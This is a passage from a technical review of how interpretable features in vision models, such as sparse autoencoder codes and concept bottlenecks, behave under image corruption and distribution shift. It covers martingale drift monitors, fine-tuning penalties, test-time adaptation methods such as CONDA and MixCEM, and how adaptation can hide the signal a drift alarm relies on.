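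Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, use a more flexible test that doesn't need a fixed block size. They train a small network to judge whether two samples come from the same distribution. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than guess. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every test. After $n$ tests with $S_n$ correct answers, the score is

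$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e\right)^n}$$

Each correct answer multiplies the score by about 1.46, and each wrong one by 0.54. These average to 1, so guessing doesn't change the expected score, which makes the score a martingale. By a theorem of Doob, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 without a real shift is therefore at most 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs. It takes at least 13 correct answers to reach 100 and trigger an alarm.

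The test used simulated images from an aircraft taxiing along a runway. When noise was added to imitate a failing camera, the alarm came after 14.9 steps on average, close to the minimum of 13. An older martingale method took 38.1 steps. Neither method gave a false alarm in the runs without a shift.

Hindy and colleagues also monitored the system's outputs to help find the cause. A failing camera changes the images but should leave the distribution of the aircraft's position on the runway the same, whereas a new airport changes both. Their framework allows a monitor on any intermediate result, so one could apply the same test to SAE codes, although they didn't use interpretable features. If the score rose for "haze" features but not for "road" features, that would suggest fog rather than a new place.

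### What an alarm on harmless fog costs

A corruption alarm may correctly detect fog but still lead to a wasted response if the fog doesn't change the model's answer. A car might brake unnecessarily, or a person might check a label that was already right. After enough wasted responses, people tend to ignore the alarm.

In the example with 10,000 images, the model would mislabel about 25 of the 70 images behind true alarms and about 50 of the 495 behind false ones, if its errors are spread evenly. So it would mislabel 13% of the flagged images, compared with 10% of all images, and the alarm would barely help someone looking for mistakes. The alarm might do somewhat better in practice, since clean images that look unusual to a detector are probably also harder to label.

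One way to reduce such alarms is to monitor how the model uses its features instead of how active they are. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) does this for tabular data. The method scores how much each input contributes to each prediction, then trains a classifier to distinguish the scores on new data from those on the training data. An input the model doesn't use has a score of zero, however much it changes. The equivalent in a vision model would be to weight each sparse feature's drift by its influence on the decision, so that a haze feature that doesn't affect the decision wouldn't set off the alarm. An engineer who wants to know whether the lens has iced over would still need a separate corruption alarm.

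How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does in response. Ferreira and colleagues note that systems can deal with degraded images by adjusting the sensor, removing noise or switching to a backup, options that don't help with an object the model has never learned. A monitor for which seven out of eight alarms are false is acceptable if it only turns on a lens heater, but not if it stops the car in traffic.

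## Can interpretable features be made more stable?

Researchers have tried to make features more stable by changing the vision model, by changing the dictionary or concept layer that extracts features from it, and by correcting the feature values computed for a single image. Most report only accuracy, which can recover even if a feature's meaning doesn't, because a classifier can learn to rely on other features.

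### Changing the model

*Mint*, the adapters in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* and the training method from Yang and colleagues all raised average accuracy on corrupted images, but none of these studies checked a named feature. In the blur experiment by Gao and colleagues, fine-tuning made a model more accurate without making its sparse codes noticeably more stable.

Fine-tuning can also destroy features that people have already named. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* measures this with an SAE trained on the original CLIP. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, only 19% of the sparse features active in the original model were still active on the same images. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 0.22 to 1.28. An FVU above 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is worse than using the average activation for every image.

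The paper's remedy, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to fine-tuning. Let $\Delta r$ be the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' vectors for the same image, $\Delta s$ the difference between their sparse codes, and $W_{dec}$ the SAE's decoder. The penalties are

$$\lVert \Delta r - W_{dec}\,\Delta s\rVert_2^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k:\,s^0_k=0} |s_k|$$

where $s^0$ is the original code, $s$ the new one and $p$ the number of features in the dictionary. The left-hand penalty keeps the change within what the dictionary can express. The right-hand one discourages features that were inactive in the original model from becoming active. The SAE always keeps 16 features per image, so a model that adds no new ones can't drop any old ones either. It can only change their strengths.

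The main comparison used four shifted test sets: artworks, sketches, unusually difficult photographs and a newly collected set of ordinary ones.

| Model | Mean accuracy on the shifted sets (%) | Original features kept (%) | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.5 | 100 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1 | 19 | 1.28 |
| Penalty on any change in the vector | 64.5 | 67 | 0.23 |
| SAE-FT | 64.6 | 78 | 0.25 |

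The paper acknowledges that simply penalising the distance each vector moves, without an SAE, achieves nearly all of the gain in accuracy. SAE-FT did better on photographs from wildlife cameras, scoring 38.1 against 34.7 for the simple penalty, although its score varied by 1.6 between training runs. The clearer benefit of SAE-FT is that it keeps more of the original features.

But the 78% compares two models on the same ordinary images. The features survived training, but whether they would survive fog is unknown, and the paper reports no results on ImageNet-C. If CLIP's grass feature already fails in fog, SAE-FT will tend to preserve the failure. One could adapt the method by giving the fine-tuned model a foggy photograph and penalising differences between its code and the original model's code for the clean version. The penalty would have to exempt features for haze and for anything the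 fog hides.

### Retuning sparsity on corrupted images

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, build sparse coding into the classifier itself. An ordinary convolutional layer computes its output in one step. Theirs searches for a sparse code $T$ that reconstructs the layer's input $X$ from a dictionary of small filters $D$:

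$$\min_T\ \tfrac12\lVert X - D*T\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert T\rVert_1$$

The symbol $*$ stands for convolution. At each step of the search, the layer moves every activity towards zero by an amount proportional to $\lambda$, and sets any activity smaller than that amount to zero. A larger $\lambda$ therefore removes more weak activities. The network learns $\lambda$ along with its other weights.

When the images become noisy, the method retunes $\lambda$ on 100 corrupted images without labels and leaves the other weights alone. Its loss rewards a larger $\lambda$ but penalises the damage to the reconstruction. These are the accuracies on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities, for a version that replaces only the first layer of a ResNet-18:

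| Model | Gaussian noise (%) | Shot noise (%) | Impulse noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| With sparse coding | 25.6 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| With sparse coding, retuned | 30.0 | 28.2 | 22.7 |

On the tiny images of CIFAR-10-C, the gain under Gaussian noise was larger, from 44.4% to 51.6% with sparse coding and to 66.8% after retuning.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from $\lambda$, because the method also allows the network's normalisation layers to be updated on the corrupted images. These layers rescale activations using a stored mean and variance, so updating them is a form of recalibration. Qin and colleagues tested an older sparse-coding network both ways. Under Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, updating only the normalisation gave 29.1%, and retuning $\lambda$ gave 29.3%. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) finds that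 methods which adapt the normalisation layers are much stronger under corruption than under other shifts, and that no approach is best for every kind of shift.

The results cover only noise, and a larger $\lambda$ might not help in fog. Suppose grass produces an activity of 1.0 and noise adds activities of 0.3 elsewhere. A threshold of 0.4 removes the noise and leaves the grass at 0.6. Fog lowers contrast, so the grass might produce only 0.35, and the same threshold would remove it. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy but not what the filters respond to, so their experiments can't show whether retuning preserves the filters' meaning.

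### Adapting a concept bottleneck without labels

The hyperbolic concept bottleneck keeps its concepts fixed after training. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, let them change as new images arrive. Their method, CONDA, works on a frozen image encoder $f$ with a concept layer $C$ and a label layer $W$:

$$\text{label scores} = W\,C f(x) + b$$

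Each row of $C$ is a concept direction, so $Cf(x)$ is the list of concept scores.

Choi and colleagues divide shifts into low-level and concept-level ones. A low-level shift, such as noise or blur, should leave the distribution of concept scores unchanged. A concept-level shift changes that distribution but should leave the distribution of labels unchanged, as when birds that usually appear over water appear over land. Snow can be either, because light snow only adds specks to a picture of a lawn, while heavy snow hides the grass.

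They identify three ways for a concept bottleneck to fail, and CONDA has a step for each:

- **The concept scores change under a low-level shift.** CONDA adjusts the concept directions until the scores for each class resemble those on the original data.
- **The label layer can't cope with a concept-level shift.** CONDA refits the weights that connect concepts to labels.
- **The list of concepts is incomplete.** CONDA adds a few new directions, usually five, and discourages them from duplicating the existing ones.

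All three steps need labels, which new images don't have, so CONDA generates pseudo-labels. It runs two other classifiers on the same encoder, CLIP's text-based one and a linear probe, and uses the more confident prediction. It also needs the mean and covariance of the concept scores for each class, saved from the original training data.

The alignment step minimises

$$\log\frac{D_{\text{own}}}{D_{\text{other}}} + \lambda\lVert C - C_s\rVert_F^2$$

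averaged over a batch of images. $D_{\text{own}}$ is the distance from an image's concept scores to the saved mean of its pseudo-label's class, measured relative to the usual spread. $D_{\text{other}}$ is the average distance to the other classes, and $C_s$ is the original concept layer.

The tests used three kinds of concept layer. These are the average accuracies per class on corrupted CIFAR images, and on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the usual backgrounds of land birds and water birds are swapped at test time:

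| Source of the concepts | CIFAR-10-C, before → after (%) | CIFAR-100-C, before → after (%) | Waterbirds, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example images of named concepts | 82.6 → 84.4 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 32.0 → 60.7 |
| Learned from the task, without names | 89.8 → 85.1 | 72.3 → 70.8 | 45.0 → 61.1 |
| A language model's list of names | 81.2 → 84.6 | 52.2 → 54.8 | 46.2 → 62.7 |

The gains under corruption are modest, and the layer of unnamed concepts became less accurate. Choi and colleagues also used only mild corruptions, at severity 2, because severity 5 made the pseudo-labels too unreliable. When they added severity-5 noise to photographs of cats and dogs, adaptation made one concept bottleneck less accurate. Its accuracy was 89.0% without adaptation, 62.0% after aligning its concept scores, and 67.6% after also refitting its label layer.

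### Whether the adapted concepts keep their meaning

CONDA seems largely to copy the classifiers that supply its pseudo-labels. All three concept layers ended within two percentage points of the better classifier's score (84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 61.1% on Waterbirds), regardless of their starting scores.

Choi and colleagues replaced CONDA's pseudo-labels with the correct labels to estimate the best possible result. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C rose to 97.3%, although the same concept bottleneck had scored only 66.0% on clean images. CONDA adapts to each batch before predicting that batch's labels, so in this experiment it was adapted using the same labels it was tested on. A concept layer that can fit almost any labels can become accurate even if its concepts are wrong.

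The alignment step can also restore a score that should have changed. Suppose photographs of sheep usually score 5 for grass, with a standard deviation of 1, and heavy snow hides the grass, correctly lowering the score to 1. CONDA treats this drop of four standard deviations as an error and adjusts the grass direction to bring the score back towards 5. The score would then look normal but would no longer measure visible grass.

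On Waterbirds, the explanations changed along with the accuracy. After adaptation, land concepts counted in favour of "waterbird", because the water birds in the test images stood on land. Choi and colleagues regard this as a successful adaptation to the new images. The new explanations describe the adapted classifier accurately, but an engineer who wanted the model to recognise birds by their bodies would probably prefer a different repair. The added concepts are more encouraging, since an automatic naming method matched three of the five to feathers, wings and beaks.

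None of these tests compared the adapted concept scores with labels for the concepts. The annotated bird photographs that Sheth and Kahou used would allow that comparison.

A later method adjusts the concept scores and leaves the concept directions unchanged. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, use four to eight labelled images per class from a new hospital or device to find concepts whose scores vary much more than they did on the original data. If a concept is unstable for more than half of the classes, they set its score to zero. Otherwise, they double its score if the concept is normally active for the class.

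On one set of blood-cell images with different staining and equipment, this raised a ResNet-34's accuracy from 37.4% to 55.0% with four images per class. Accuracy on the original images hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the same images raised accuracy on the new set to 75.7% but lowered accuracy on the original images from 99.8% to 63.0%.

Ignoring a concept is a fairly transparent repair, because a doctor can see that the model no longer uses, for example, cytoplasm colour. Doubling a concept's score is harder to justify, because if the detector has started to respond to the wrong thing, doubling gives the mistake more weight. He and colleagues support their claim of greater faithfulness with heat maps of a few images rather than measurements of concept accuracy.

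### Realigning a sparse dictionary

Training a new SAE on the shifted data can recover much of what a generic SAE loses, but people then have to name the new features. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the old features and changes only their decoder directions.

The idea is that activations mostly vary along a limited number of directions, and a shift can rotate these away from the ones the dictionary covers. Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the projection onto the main directions of the new activations, and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ the projection onto the main directions of the dictionary. The faithfulness gap is

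$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\rVert_F$$

Lim, Kim and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the projection error lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$. To reduce $\Delta$, they find the main directions of about 2,000 unlabelled activations collected from the new data. They then rotate the dictionary into the space these directions span, changing it as little as possible. Finally, they refit the decoder to reconstruct the new activations well without moving too far from the rotated dictionary.

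They tested this on a small artificial network and on three language models, not on images. The shifted text included newer web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to induce false statements. One test used GPT-2 with a transcoder, which is related to an SAE but predicts a block's output from its input. They removed the 32 most important features and measured the effect on the model's prediction. On the prompts designed to induce false statements, the normalised effect rose from 0.74 to 0.96 after adaptation, which suggests that the dictionary had become better at identifying what the model used. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the same measure for an SAE rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. Adaptation took under three seconds for the two smaller models, compared with 39 minutes to four hours for retraining.

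Rotation alone closed the gap for GPT-2 but lowered the effect to 0.44. A dictionary can therefore cover the right space even when its individual features have the wrong directions.

Because the encoder is fixed, this method could improve the reconstruction of a foggy lawn but not the grass score. Suppose the encoder measures grass along (1, 0), and fog moves the activation for grass from (5, 0) to (4, 3). The grass score is now 4, and the old decoder reconstructs (4, 0). A new decoder direction of (1, 0.75) reconstructs (4, 3) exactly, but the score is still 4. If fog had reduced the score to zero, no decoder direction could reconstruct the grass, because zero times any direction is zero. The method also can't stop a feature from firing on the wrong thing. Lim, Kim and colleagues warn that keeping activations the same doesn't guarantee that they keep the same meaning.

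### Correcting one image at a time

If a person can still see the grass in a foggy image, they can correct a concept bottleneck model's score for grass by hand. In the original design, once someone has corrected all the concept scores, the corruption can no longer affect the prediction.

Many newer models give up this guarantee. A list of concepts seldom contains everything needed to predict the label, so these models pass extra information from the image to the label layer. For example, a concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. This improves accuracy on clean images, but Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that it makes human corrections much less useful on noisy ones. The extra information stays in the vector after the correction, and noise has corrupted it too. They call this leakage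 poisoning. Even with every concept corrected, a CEM was significantly less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones.

Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept's vector into a part that is the same for every image and a part that depends on the image. If $\bar c$ is the shared part, $r(x)$ the image's own part and $p$ the predicted probability that the concept is present, the vector is

$$c = \bar c + \big(1-H(p)\big)\,r(x), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

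The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. At $p=0.9$, the model keeps 53% of the image's own part, and at $p=0.5$ it keeps none. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images, so the model relies more on the shared part for those images. During training, the model also drops the image's own part at random so that it learns to work without that part.

The main tests replaced up to 10% of the values in each image with extreme ones, as in salt-and-pepper noise. MixCEM benefited much more from human corrections than a CEM, with an improvement of up to about 48% on animal photographs when the model had only a tenth of the concepts. The advantage also appeared under blur and reduced resolution, but it was smaller without human corrections. With a quarter of the bird concepts, 5% noise and no corrections, MixCEM labelled 29.7% of birds correctly and a CEM 24.1%, compared with about 74%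 for both on clean images.

MixCEM makes corrections effective again, but it leaves the meaning of each concept to the person making the corrections. Its concept predictions were slightly worse than a CEM's on clean images in most tests. The entropy rule could also fail if a corruption makes the model confidently wrong. Fog that washes out green might lower the grass probability to 0.01, and the model would then keep 92% of the corrupted information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that the expert may also be unable to correct a concept if the corruption hides it.

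VS2, the automatic alternative, strengthens only features that are already active, so it can't reactivate a grass feature that fog has deactivated. It would also strengthen any active haze feature. Chatzoudis and colleagues compare VS2 with an idealised version and conclude that the main difficulty is choosing which features matter for the task.

### Adaptation can silence an alarm

A monitor that uses adapted features may miss the corruption that made adaptation necessary. For example, CONDA's alignment step reduces the distance between concept scores and their class average, and detectors such as SAID rely on a similar distance. If fog lowers the average grass score from 5 to 3 and adaptation raises it back to 4.9, an alarm that triggers below 4 will not go off, even if the score no longer measures grass.

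The other methods would affect different monitors. The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer does not change the sparse codes, so a monitor that reads them would work as before, but one based on reconstruction error would lose much of its signal. The corrections from He et al. come after the concept scores are computed, so a monitor could still read the original scores.

CONDA also starts each batch from the settings it learned on the previous one, so a few foggy batches with bad pseudo-labels could cause errors on later, clear images. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) addresses the risk that an adapted model may eventually degrade by combining adaptation with monitoring that needs no labels from the new data.

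The amount of adaptation could itself serve as a warning. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the retuned $\lambda$ rose steadily with severity for every type of noise, so an unusually high value would suggest that a batch is noisy. With CONDA, an engineer could track how far the concept directions have moved. The engineer could also keep the original concept layer running beside the adapted one and connect the alarm to the original. This would add little computation because both layers use the same image vector.
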